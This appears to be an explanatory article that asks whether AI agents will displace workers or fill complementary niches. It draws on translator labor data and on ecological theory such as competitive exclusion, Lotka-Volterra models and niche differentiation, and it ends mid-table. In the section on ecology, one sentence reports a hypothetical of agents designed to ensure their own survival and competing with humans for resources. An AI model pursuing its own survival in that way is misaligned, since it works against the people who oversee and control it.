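# Will AI agents displace humans from economic roles or settle into complementary niches?

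## What displacement and complementarity mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) displaces people when it takes over work they were paid to do, and complements them when it makes their remaining work more valuable. Earlier machines did both, often in the same industry at the same time. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little human direction, have revived the question of which effect will prevail. Economists and AI researchers disagree about the answer, and some describe the dispute in terms from ecology.

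AI could affect translators in several ways. Their job includes reading the source text, drafting, checking terminology, revising, dealing with the client and taking responsibility for mistakes. AI could take over only the drafting, or it could take over the whole job. Translators could also keep the job but earn less per page. Or clients could respond to cheap drafts by ordering so much more translation that they need more people to check it.

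The figures so far point in several directions. For China, 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI Taking Translators' Rice Bowls?"), reported numbers that the dean of a Beijing translation school drew from an industry survey. Companies there deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs by machine alone and about 40% as machine text that a person then corrects, which the trade calls post-editing. Some 99.1% of professional translators work with machine help. Yet the number of people in the trade, about 6.9 million, was still growing by 0.9% a year, even though the industry's recorded output shrank in 2025. (The official count leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation.)

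In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* lists 73,900 jobs in 2025 and projects 2% growth by 2035, against 3% for all occupations. The projection relies on the judgment that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases, which may already be out of date. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the US after 2010 and found lower translator employment where people used Google Translate more. Both findings can be true, because an occupation can add jobs and still have fewer than it would have had without machine translation.

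### Four kinds of loss

People who argue about whether AI "takes jobs" often mean different things by the phrase. They may mean that a person loses a task, loses an occupation, keeps the work at lower pay, or can no longer earn a living from any kind of work.

In post-editing, a machine drafts the translation and a translator corrects it. The translator keeps the job but loses the task of drafting, which can be a relief or a demotion. Translators in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) described pressure to speed up with AI in ways that conflicted with their own standards of quality. Clients often run a text through an AI tool and then hire someone to fix the result, and fixing it may take more work than translating from scratch.

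In translation, losing an occupation means leaving the field for other work or never getting into it. A profession can shrink this way without any layoffs. According to POLITICO Europe's *Who killed the EU's translators?* (2023), the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, recruited 112 translators in 2013 and 59 in 2022. The people who lost out were mostly young graduates, who would not appear in a count of layoffs.

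Lower pay is harder to see in the statistics. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators on an online platform with similar freelancers in construction design, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The translators' earnings from translation fell by an average of 29.7% relative to the comparison group. They were also getting fewer jobs, and a later review, *AI and jobs* (2025), describes translators' earnings falling without significant changes in price. This suggests that freelancers' earnings fell more because they lost work than because their rates dropped. Among 114 Belgian translators in a survey reported in The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025), just over a third had lower turnover in 2024 than the year before, about a third had the same, and slightly under a third had more. Official US wage data would miss much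 of this because they exclude the self-employed, who hold 28% of the country's translating and interpreting jobs.

Displacement from one occupation doesn't directly show whether people could lose the ability to live by work. A translator who gives up translating can usually become a teacher or a project manager. A person loses their livelihood only if every occupation open to them pays too little to live on, which depends on the whole economy. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by a large group of social and computer scientists, points out that the final effect on wages and employment depends on where workers are displaced, where employers need more of them, and the indirect effects of both. Extrapolating from translators to all workers, whether optimistically or pessimistically, leaves out these other effects.

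### Wages, substitutes and complements

The basic theory of wages starts with the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output that one more hour of work adds when everything else stays the same. In a competitive market, employers keep hiring until the value of that last hour equals the wage. Suppose a translator can correct four pages of machine text an hour and clients pay €10 a page for correction. An hour of correction is worth €40, which is about what a competing agency would pay for it. If clients decide that the raw machine text is good enough, that hour is worth almost nothing, even though the translator is just as skilled as before.

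A machine can raise or lower the value of human work. Two inputs are substitutes if a cheaper supply of one lowers demand for the other, and complements if it raises that demand. Economists measure how readily producers swap inputs by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, producers use the inputs in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per truck. If it is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable and producers buy only the cheaper one.

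Substitution is only half of the story, because cheaper machines also make the product cheaper, and customers then buy more of it. In the textbook case (two inputs, competitive firms, constant returns to scale, a fixed wage and a small price change) the two effects combine as follows:

change in labor demand = machines' share of costs × (η − σ) × fall in the machine price

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and η is the percentage by which sales rise when the product's price falls by 1%. Say machines make up 40% of the cost of a translated page and their price drops by 10%. If σ is 2 and η is 0.5, agencies want 6% fewer hours from translators. If the technology is the same but customers respond more strongly to price, so that η is 3, agencies want 4% more hours.

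The Commission's translation department looks like a case of weak demand growth. It had about 2,450 permanent staff and produced about 2 million pages in 2013, by POLITICO Europe's figures. In 2025, according to the European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026), it produced 2,499,000 pages with a total staff of 1,895. Outside contractors did 26% of the work in the earlier year and, as the European Commission reports elsewhere, 36% in the later one. Setting their pages aside, in-house output grew by roughly 8% while output per head grew by roughly 40%. Staff numbers had to fall. (The two headcounts may not cover exactly the same people, so these are rough estimates.)

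Not all of this was due to machines. The European Commission's *DG Translation Management Plan 2013* (2012) announced staff cuts under pressure to save money, half a year before the department's new machine translation service was due to start. Outsourced pages also rose by about 70%, so some of the lost work went to other people.

The Commission's machine translation service, which EU staff and other eligible users can use directly, translated 19 million pages in 2017 and 890 million in 2025. That is over 350 pages for every page from the translation department. Cheap translation created enormous new demand, as optimists about automation would predict, but almost all of it was for raw machine output.

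Other freelance work shows a similar mixture. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a pattern of substitution, in which categories with relatively heavy ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork and those with light use gained it. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. But six categories gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share despite light use. The comparison correlates shares from two separate datasets, so it cannot show that clients who stopped hiring writers used ChatGPT instead.

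The same tool can also complement one worker and replace another. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research that found rising demand for skilled freelancers and falling demand for novices in fields that benefit from generative AI, such as machine learning programming.

When an agent is a perfect substitute for a person, its price caps the person's wage. If an agent corrects a page to the same standard for €1, a translator who corrects four pages an hour cannot earn more than €4 an hour from that work, however skilled it is. Whether the translator loses an occupation or a livelihood depends on two thresholds. The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which a person will take a job, and it depends on their other options, savings and public benefits. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can live. A translator with a reservation wage of €15 an hour will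 leave the trade long before pay falls to €4, and so lose an occupation. The translator loses a livelihood only if every other trade also pays less than the subsistence wage. If AI makes food and housing cheaper, the subsistence wage falls.

The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers. It can fall while workers get richer. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and workers' income rises from 60 to 80, they earn a third more, but their share drops from 60% to 40%. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence that people are losing their livelihoods, though it does show who is getting most of the gains.

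### What is different about an AI agent

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) describes AI agents as computer programs with some autonomy to perform tasks that previously required a person. It distinguishes autonomy as a capability from autonomy as a right. An agent may be able to negotiate a contract but lack permission to sign it, and whoever grants that permission accepts responsibility for the result. Yang and Zhai also expect most agents to act as proxies for the people or companies that own them. When an agent takes over a translator's work, the money the translator would have earned goes to the agent's owner, to the company that sells the AI, or to the client as a lower price.

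Looms and tractors also replaced human labor on their owners' behalf, but the number of agents can grow faster. An agency that wants another human translator has to find someone who spent years learning two languages. To add another agent, it runs another copy of the same software and pays for the compute (the computing resources AI systems run on). Training the first copy is expensive, but additional copies need no further training. Competition between sellers should then push the price of an agent's work toward the cost of its compute. When demand for translation jumps, new copies can meet it well before new translators have graduated.

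Agents can also work with one another without a person in between. An older translation engine returns a draft, and a person has to take the next step. One agent can draft a contract in French, pass it to a second agent that checks the legal terms, and send the result to a third that works for the customer. Much office work consists of carrying information from one step to the next, and a chain of agents requires less of that work.

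As of November 2026, *AI Behavioral Science* describes AI systems that deliver goods and drive passengers without direct human supervision, and swarms of agents that coordinate in ways nobody anticipated. People also use AI to do work outside their own occupations. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 43.5% of work messages to ChatGPT about occupation-specific tasks come from people in a different occupation.

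### Why ecology, and what the two sides expect

Some people have started to think of AI agents as a population, because agents multiply and deal with each other. Like a species, they can increase until they run short of resources, which for agents include chips, electricity and paying customers. Yang and Zhai write that if agents had the goal of ensuring their own survival, humans and AI would resemble two species competing for finite resources, although they think such designs are unlikely to become common. Ecologists have spent about a century working out when two populations that live on the same resources can both persist, and when one eliminates the other (competitive exclusion). A population's niche is the conditions and resources it needs, together with its effect on them. By analogy, a human niche in the economy is work that people can live on. The analogy is appealing because it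 replaces the vague question of whether AI is "good for workers" with the more precise question of whether there is any such work that agents would not crowd people out of. But it has obvious weaknesses, since translators who lose their clients do not die out as a species can, and owners decide how many copies of an agent to run.

Those who expect displacement argue that agents differ from earlier machines, which could do only some tasks and so left weavers and typists other trades to go to. If agents can do every task, including any new ones that economic growth creates, the cost of compute caps wages in every trade at once. As compute gets cheaper, the cap falls, and no market force keeps it from falling below what a person needs to live on.

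Those who expect complementarity argue that agents will not do everything, and that whatever they cannot do, or are not legally allowed to do, will become the scarce part of production and rise in price as the rest gets cheaper. Customers may also prefer a person for some services even when a machine is just as good. And even if agents become better at every task, compute is limited, so their owners will use it where the agents' lead is largest and leave the remaining work to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. This last argument holds only while compute is scarce enough to have more valuable uses than replacing the cheapest human labor, and even then the work left to people may not pay enough to live on.

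## Competitive exclusion in ecology

Ecology's version of the argument for displacement is the competitive exclusion principle: if two populations depend on the same limiting resource in the same way, one will eventually eliminate the other. A resource is limiting if its scarcity stops a population from growing. Lions and hyenas compete for prey but not for air, because there is plenty of air.

The principle applies only if the two populations share a single limiting resource. Their environment must also stay constant, because a change in temperature or food could shift the advantage from one population to the other before either disappears. The weaker population must have no refuge, meaning a place that the stronger one can't reach or where the stronger one does worse. And the competition must last long enough for the weaker population to die out.

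The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960): "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He wrote that he had deliberately chosen four ambiguous words because ecologists did not yet know the principle's exact limits. In his longer version, if two populations that don't interbreed share the same territory and niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other dies out. Hardin thought that in practice one always would multiply faster, because no two real growth rates are exactly equal.

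He illustrated this with a savings bank with only two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes away $1 million, drawing on each account in proportion to its size. The limit on total savings stands for limited food and shelter, and the interest rates stand for how fast each species multiplies. The second depositor eventually has everything, but if the two start with equal sums and the bank pays interest once a year, the first still has 1% after about 47,000 years.

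### Experiments with Paramecium

The classic experiments used Paramecium, a genus of single-celled pond organisms. The Russian biologist Gause grew two species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, in glass tubes with bacteria as food, as he described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). The bacteria could not multiply in the salt solution, so he controlled how much food there was. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge until the animals sank to the bottom, drew off the old liquid and added a fresh ration of bacteria. Every other day he also rinsed the animals to keep their waste from building up. This setup came close to meeting all the conditions for competitive exclusion, with one food, a constant environment and no place for either species to hide.

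Alone, each species grew until the food could support no more. In one series, *P. aurelia* leveled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. Gause measured total volume because *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of *P. caudatum*. When he put them together, both grew for about five days, until they were eating all the food. After that, *P. aurelia* kept growing at the expense of *P. caudatum*, which eventually disappeared.

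Gause's counting method helped decide the outcome. Every day he removed and destroyed a tenth of each tube's contents to count the animals. *P. aurelia*, whose maximum growth rate was about 40% higher, replaced its losses sooner and then took some of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating. The daily sampling had the same effect as the withdrawals in Hardin's bank.

*P. aurelia* was the better competitor only under some conditions. The bacteria in these tubes produced waste that slowed *P. caudatum*'s growth. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* grew faster, but *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that Paramecium itself produces, so the winner depended on whether growth rate or waste tolerance mattered more. Hardin describes an even less predictable case. For more than a decade, Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated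 the other, but the winner varied even when Park held conditions as constant as he could.

*P. caudatum* died out next to one competitor but survived alongside a third species of *Paramecium*, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure, shows the two coexisting in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast.

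### The competition equations

Gause was testing equations that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had published in 1926 and that the American Alfred Lotka had analyzed further in 1932. They start from a single species growing alone. It multiplies quickly at first, slows down as it fills its environment, and stops at its carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support. A second species slows it further by using some of the same resources:

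dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt is the rate at which the first grows or shrinks. K₁ is the first species' carrying capacity, and r₁ is its maximum growth rate per individual. The competition coefficient α measures how much of species 1's capacity each member of species 2 uses, relative to a member of species 1. If α is 0.4, ten members of species 2 use as much of that capacity as four members of species 1. β measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way. The fraction at the end of the first line is the share of species 1's capacity that is still free.

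To see whether species 1 can survive, suppose that species 2 has already filled the environment and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. N₂ then equals K₂, and N₁ is close to zero. The free share for species 1 is (K₁ − αK₂)/K₁, so it can grow only if K₁ is larger than αK₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 can grow when it is rare only if K₂ is larger than βK₁. That leaves four possible outcomes, which Nguyen and Yin (2016), in *Coexistence and Exclusion of Stochastic Competitive Lotka-Volterra Models*, set out as follows:

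| Can species 1 grow when rare? | Can species 2 grow when rare? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both survive, at the same final sizes wherever they start |
| Yes | No | Species 1 eliminates species 2 |
| No | Yes | Species 2 eliminates species 1 |
| No | No | The species with a large enough head start eliminates the other |

Nguyen and Yin also add random disturbances to the equations. In the last row's case, either species can then die out from any starting point, even if it had a head start.

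The exclusion principle follows from these conditions. If two species use one resource in exactly the same way, each individual limits the other species' growth as much as its own species' growth, so α and β are both 1. For both to survive, K₁ would have to be larger than K₂ and K₂ larger than K₁, which is impossible.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in either condition, so in the basic equations multiplying faster speeds up the outcome but doesn't help a species survive. Faster growth does help if something keeps killing part of both populations, because a slow breeder takes longer to replace its losses. Adding a loss of 10% a day to the equations lowers the capacity of *P. aurelia* by about 9% and that of *P. caudatum* by about 13%, using the growth rates Gause measured.

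A worked example shows that competitors don't have to be identical for one to eliminate the other. Let species 1 have a carrying capacity of 100 and species 2 a capacity of 200, with a competition coefficient of 0.4 both ways. When species 2 fills the environment, it takes up 0.4 × 200 = 80 of species 1's 100 places. That leaves 20 free, so species 1 can grow. Species 2 can grow too, since a full population of species 1 takes up only 40 of its 200 places. Both survive, and they stop growing when

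N₁ + 0.4N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.4N₁ = 200

which gives about 24 of species 1 and 190 of species 2. Species 1 has survived, but with less than a quarter of the population it would have had alone.

If the capacity of species 2, the stronger species, rises to 300 and everything else stays the same, then at that capacity it takes up 0.4 × 300 = 120 of species 1's places. There are only 100, so species 1 dies out, even though the overlap between the two species hasn't changed. This happens once the capacity of species 2 passes 250. If the analogy with work holds, people could lose out to AI agents even though the two overlap only in part.

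The decline can still be slow. With species 2 at 300, a small population of species 1 shrinks at a fifth of its maximum growth rate. If that maximum is 10% a year, the population loses about 2% a year and takes around 35 years to halve. Someone observing both species for only the first few years could easily conclude that they were coexisting.

### The R* rule

The coefficients α and β measure how much two species limit each other's growth, but they leave out the resource the species compete for. The ecologist David Tilman centered his theory on that resource. For each species, R* (pronounced "R star") is the resource level at which births balance deaths. The population grows above that level and shrinks below it. According to Tilman's rule, when several species compete for a single limiting resource, the one with the lowest R* outcompetes the others.

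Suppose two species both lose 10% of their population a day. For every unit of food in the water, births add 2% a day to species A and 1.25% to species B. A needs 5 units of food to break even, and B needs 8. If B lives alone, it grows until it has eaten the food down to 8 units. That is more than A needs, so A can move in and multiply until it has eaten the food down to 5 units. At that level, B's births are only 6.25% a day, less than its deaths, so it starves even though A never attacks it.

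Biologists can measure R* by growing each species alone and checking how much of the resource is left, and so predict the winner before the two species meet. Many experiments with plankton have supported the rule. Ecologists have tested it less often on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource limiting. When two resources are limiting, the rule allows two species to coexist if each has the lower R* for a different resource.

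### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, seem to contradict the competitive exclusion principle. Many species live together in largely uniform water and need mostly the same things, such as light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, argued that natural waters are very short of nutrients, at least in summer, so competition should be severe and one species should have eliminated all the others.

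He replied that the principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so wherever it fails, at least one of them must be false. Hutchinson thought the false assumption was equilibrium, because conditions in the water change before any species has time to eliminate the others. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, expresses this as a comparison of two timescales. Coexistence becomes possible when the environment changes about as fast as one species could eliminate the other under constant conditions.

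Stevenson tested this in a computer simulation, in which two species looked for the same food on a grid of 2,500 cells and differed only in how readily they reproduced. In a constant environment, the fastest breeder drove the slowest to extinction in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. A somewhat slower breeder took 1,223 generations to do the same. With summers and winters, some pairs coexisted. The slow breeders stored enough food to get through the winter, and the fast breeders recovered quickly afterward. But pairs coexisted only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate.

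Other exceptions also occur because a condition of the principle doesn't hold. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) reports that the Arctic environment is often so harsh that it overrides competition, and related plants with extremely similar needs frequently grow together. *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) shows that in equations with many species, a continuous range of very similar species can sometimes coexist. In other cases, species form tight clusters with gaps between them, depending on how quickly competition weakens as species become less alike. There is no general rule for how similar two species can be before one excludes the other.

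### Whether evidence could refute the principle

Another objection is that no observation could count against the principle. Hardin himself described the problem. An ecologist puts two apparently similar species together and waits. If one dies out, the ecologist declares the principle proved. If both survive, the ecologist looks for some subtle difference between them, and any two species differ in something.

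Hardin accepted that the principle can't be tested alone, and replied that the same is true of Newton's first law. The law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, but gravity acts on every body. If a planet moves in a curve, physicists conclude that a force is acting on it and keep the law. They test the whole theory to which the law belongs. Hardin wanted ecologists to treat exclusion the same way, as one part of a larger theory, and to look for an explanation whenever two species appear to coexist.

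Four months later, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in the same journal, argued that there was little justification for believing the principle as usually stated, and that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence.

The comparison with Newton works only if ecologists can measure the overlap between two species without first looking at which survived. Physicists can do the equivalent because they calculate the force on a planet from the masses and distances of other bodies. Gause managed it once, with two species of yeast that stop growing when too much alcohol builds up. From their growth in a shared tube, he calculated that a given volume of the first species held back the second 1.25 times as much as the same volume of the second did. He then measured how much alcohol each species produced, and with some oxygen in the tubes, the ratio was also 1.25. With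 almost no oxygen, the growth estimate was about 3.1 and the alcohol ratio about 2.1, and he suspected that other waste products were involved.

The four-word version is therefore close to irrefutable, but a prediction based on measured overlap or a measured R* can be wrong. Similarly, the claim that people will keep their jobs because they have a different niche from AI agents isn't a testable prediction unless someone has first specified which differences count and how large they need to be.

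## Niche differentiation and stable coexistence

Competitors can coexist if their niches differ enough. Ecologists call this difference niche differentiation. To predict coexistence, they need to define a niche and measure how much difference is enough.

### What a niche is

The American zoologist Joseph Grinnell, who developed the idea of the niche in 1917, thought of it as a place in an environment that a species could fill. For Grinnell, a bird called the California thrasher filled one of the minor niches of the chaparral, a dense shrubland. The British ecologist Charles Elton, writing in 1927, thought of a niche as a role that more than one species could have. As Colwell and Rangel recount in *Hutchinson's duality* (2009), Elton noted that the arctic fox and the spotted hyena both eat birds' eggs and carrion, and concluded that they occupy the same two niches.

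For Grinnell and Elton, a niche could stand empty until a species filled it. Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, instead defined the niche as a property of the species. On a graph with one axis for water temperature and another for the size of the algae that a small crustacean eats, the combinations at which the crustacean can persist indefinitely form an area. Adding an axis for salinity turns the area into a volume, and Hutchinson's niche has one axis for each factor that matters to the species.

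Elton's niche resembles a job opening, and Hutchinson's resembles the set of jobs a particular person could live on. Wakil and Justus (2022), in *The niche in niche based theorizing*, object that if niches belong to species, no niche can exist without a species. Ecologists would then struggle to explain why communities made up of different species have similar structures.

Hutchinson's version distinguishes a species' fundamental niche, which covers all the conditions in which it could persist without competitors, from its realized niche, the part it keeps when competitors are present. His example was two freshwater shrimps in the British Isles. *Gammarus deubeni* can live in fresh and brackish water, and in Ireland it had the fresh water to itself, but in most of England *G. pulex* occupied the fresh water. *G. pulex* can multiply two or three times as fast, and Hutchinson inferred that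 it outcompetes *G. deubeni* wherever both could live, leaving *G. deubeni* a refuge in brackish water. This explanation is incomplete, because *G. deubeni* was also missing from some suitable places that had no competitor.

Hutchinson also considered a species whose fundamental niche lies entirely inside a competitor's, so it has no refuge the competitor cannot enter. The species dies out if the competitor does better everywhere in that niche, but both can survive if the species does better in some part of it. People would be in this position if AI agents could do every kind of human work.

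### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

How much two niches must differ depends on how unequal the competitors are. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000) calls coexistence stable if each species recovers when it becomes rare, and distinguishes two kinds of mechanism that help species coexist.

Stabilizing mechanisms make members of a species compete more with each other than with members of other species. Suppose two species of bird eat different seeds. If one becomes rare, more of its seeds go uneaten, so the survivors have plenty of food and their numbers recover. Predators can have the same effect if they concentrate on whichever species is more common.

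Equalizing mechanisms reduce the fitness difference between the species, which is how much better a competitor one is overall. A parasite that weakens the stronger species would do this if it did the same harm whether that species was common or rare.

Equalizing mechanisms can't produce stable coexistence without some niche difference. Two species might have identical niches but carrying capacities of 100 and 200. Once the stronger species fills the environment, the few remaining members of the weaker species, if its maximum growth rate is 10% a year, halve in number about every seven years. If a parasite cuts the stronger species' capacity to 101, halving takes almost 700 years, but the weaker species still dies out. Even if the two species were exactly equal, chance births and deaths would eventually eliminate one of them, because nothing would help a species recover when it became rare,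 as Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine explain in *A niche for neutrality* (2007).

### The condition for coexistence

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, both species survive if K₁ > αK₂ and K₂ > βK₁. When α and β are equal, the two requirements fit on one line:

ρ < K₁/K₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the niche overlap, which in this case equals the competition coefficient. It is 0 if the species don't compete and 1 if each limits the other as much as it limits itself. K₁/K₂ is the fitness ratio, which measures competitive advantage. If α and β differ, the formulas in Song, Barabás and Saavedra's *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (2019) give an overlap of √(αβ) and a fitness ratio of (K₁/K₂) × √(β/α), and the condition keeps the same form.

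In the worked example for those equations, the overlap was 0.4 and the capacities were 100 and 200. The fitness ratio was therefore 0.5, between 0.4 and 2.5, so both species survived. Raising the stronger species' capacity to 300 lowered the ratio to 0.33, below 0.4, and the weaker species died out.

The value of 1/ρ is the largest advantage that a given niche difference can offset. With an overlap of 0.9, the weaker species survives only if the stronger one's fitness is less than 1.11 times its own. With an overlap of 0.4 the limit is 2.5 times, and with 0.1 it is ten times. **A fixed difference between two competitors stops protecting the weaker one once the stronger one's advantage is large enough.**

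The weaker species can also become very rare before it reaches the limit. If the overlap is 0.4, raising the stronger species' capacity from 200 to 240 lowers the weaker one's stable population from 24 to about 5, though both still survive.

Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine illustrate the same point with a model of two annual plant species. Both grow back from seed each year, so a species that produces more offspring has an advantage. In the table, competition of 1 means a plant suffers as much from a neighbor of the other species as from one of its own. The last column follows from their equation.

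| Offspring per plant without competition (weaker, stronger) | Competition between species, relative to within species | Weaker species when rare |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2, 12.8 | 1 | Shrinks 44% a year |
| 9.8, 10.2 | 1 | Shrinks 4% a year |
| 7.2, 12.8 | 0.55 | Shrinks 4% a year |
| 8.1, 11.9 | 0.55 | Grows 16% a year |

Almost closing the gap in offspring slows the weaker species' decline from 44% to 4% a year. Reducing competition between the species to 0.55 has the same effect. Under either change alone, the weaker species still declines, but it recovers when competition is 0.55 and the gap in offspring is also somewhat smaller, at 8.1 against 11.9.

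An experiment had a similar result with two aquatic species that used different parts of the light spectrum and were about equally good at competing for phosphorus. According to *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, the difference in light use may have been enough to stabilize that competition. When the species competed for nitrogen, one had a much larger advantage, which the difference in light use could not offset.

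### How similar is too similar

Ecologists once hoped to find a general limit to how similar two species can be and still coexist, called limiting similarity. In 1959 Hutchinson suggested that similar species living side by side tend to differ in size by a factor of about 1.3, but later research overturned this as a general rule. Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins derived a limit from the Lotka-Volterra equations in 1967. No single number works for every pair because, under Chesson's condition, how much two species can overlap and still coexist depends on how unequal they are as competitors.

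In theory, two species with an overlap of 0.99 can coexist if their fitness differs by less than 1%. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, warn against citing the theory as proof that arbitrarily similar species can coexist. One difficulty is that overlap and fitness rarely change separately. A bird that switches from small seeds to large ones overlaps less with a bird that eats small seeds, but it may also find less food. Song and colleagues analyzed models that track the resources themselves and found that changing the overlap almost always changes the fitness ratio too, which can help or hurt the weaker species.

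Field and laboratory studies also give reason to be cautious about assuming that difference protects species from exclusion. *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* (Adler, Detto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 84 studies, 13 of which looked at how evolution shapes niche and fitness differences. Many of these 13 found that the evolutionary distance between two species tracks their fitness difference more closely than their niche difference, so distant relatives may be more likely than close ones to exclude each other. AI agents are very unlike people, but that similarly doesn't show that they would leave people a niche.

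The measurements are less solid than the theory. Of the 64 studies in the review that fitted a model to data, only six checked the model against independent data. Chesson's condition applies only to pairs of species. Three or more species may not all survive even if each can grow when rare, because the arrival of one can lead to the loss of another.

### Darwin's finches and MacArthur's warblers

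Competition can itself push niches apart. In character displacement, two similar species evolve to differ more where they live together than where each lives alone. (The term has nothing to do with the displacement of workers.)

The best-known case is the ground finches of the Galápagos Islands. Hutchinson cites the ornithologist David Lack, who compared the beaks of *Geospiza fortis* and *G. fuliginosa*. On islands with both species, *G. fortis* has a clearly larger beak. On Daphne and Crossman, where Lack found only one of the two, the beaks were of intermediate size, presumably because a bird does best on medium-sized food when it has no competition from the other species. Biologists in the 1970s and 1980s questioned many examples like this one, because the available seeds can also differ between islands.

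Peter and Rosemary Grant later observed the process as it happened. A larger finch, *G. magnirostris*, had settled on Daphne and competed with *G. fortis* for large seeds. Food ran short in a drought 22 years after the larger species arrived, and many *G. fortis* with large beaks starved. Their deaths reduced the average beak size of *G. fortis* and so moved the species away from its competitor's niche, but the birds that depended on large seeds did not themselves adapt. Workers differ from these birds in that they can change occupation within a lifetime.

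Species can also divide up a habitat they share. For a 1958 study, MacArthur watched five species of warbler that appeared to be a clear exception to competitive exclusion because they all ate insects in the same spruce forests of the northeastern United States. He divided the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long the birds spent in each. The Cape May warbler, for example, fed mostly on the outer branches near the top, while the bay-breasted warbler fed mostly in the interior at middle height. The species also moved differently as they hunted, so they probably found different insects.

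The warblers' feeding zones overlapped a good deal, and feeding in different places doesn't prove that coexistence is stable. To prove stability, an ecologist would have to show that each species recovers after becoming rare. The Cape May and bay-breasted warblers also seemed to depend on occasional outbreaks of a caterpillar, the spruce budworm, which gave them far more food than usual. Dividing up the trees may therefore explain only part of why all five species persisted.

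### Coexistence, mutualism and refuges

Two species can coexist stably and still harm each other, as in the worked example, where both populations end up smaller than they would be alone. In a mutualism, each population does better because the other is present, as when bees feed on nectar and pollinate the flowers. The Lotka-Volterra equations can represent this with negative competition coefficients. If both coefficients are −0.4 and the capacities are again 100 and 200, the populations settle at about 214 and 286, each larger than it would be alone.

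Ecologists have studied mutualism less than competition. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) attribute this to a few early models that led a century of coexistence research to focus mostly on competitors. Adler and colleagues reply that existing theory can handle mutualism as long as the model doesn't predict endless growth. In the equations above, populations grow endlessly if each species helps the other too strongly. For example, with both coefficients at −1, each new member of one species makes room for another member of the other, so neither population stops growing.

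Mutualism also differs from coexistence in that a mutualist gains when its partner's capacity rises, while a weaker competitor loses when the stronger one's capacity rises. A worker who keeps a job because AI agents have not taken it over is coexisting with them. An example of mutualism is a worker whose pay rises because agents have become more capable.

A species confined to a refuge doesn't depend on a fitness ratio to survive there. *G. duebeni* persists in brackish water however well *G. pulex* does in fresh water. But the brackish water can feed only so many animals, and it remains a refuge only while *G. pulex* can't tolerate the salt. A count of the species surviving in England would include both and miss that *G. duebeni* has lost almost all the fresh water.

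### Niche construction

Species can also change their own niches. Beavers dam streams, and their offspring inherit the ponds. Biologists call this niche construction and study how it affects the survival and evolution of later generations.

People do it on a far larger scale. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, measures part of the effect in energy. A human body at rest uses about 80 watts. In 2014, average energy use per person, including fuel and electricity, ranged from 200 watts in South Sudan to 9,500 in the United States and 26,000 in Qatar. This energy lets people live and work where they otherwise could not, such as Antarctica and the International Space Station. Hamilton argues that the distinction between a fundamental and a realized niche becomes unclear for a species that keeps expanding both.

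The quantities in Chesson's condition can change when a species creates new niches, as humans do. People have repeatedly created new kinds of work, and doing so again could raise the number of people the economy can employ or reduce their overlap with AI agents. But other species can also use a new niche, as ducks and frogs do in beaver ponds. If agents can do the new work as well as people can, creating it doesn't reduce the overlap.

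## Translating the ecology into the economics of work

Ecologists predict whether a species will survive competition from two things: its overlap with the competitor and the size of the competitor's advantage. To make the same prediction about people and AI agents, economists need to decide what corresponds to food, what makes one side stronger, and how to measure the overlap before anyone knows who has lost work. The closest translation looks like this:

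| Ecology | Economics of work |
|---|---|
| Limiting resource | Paid demand for a kind of work |
| Population size | The number of people, or running copies of an agent, that this demand supports |
| Competitive advantage | Lower cost per unit of output of the same quality |
| Niche overlap | Substitutability, or how readily buyers replace one side's work with the other's |
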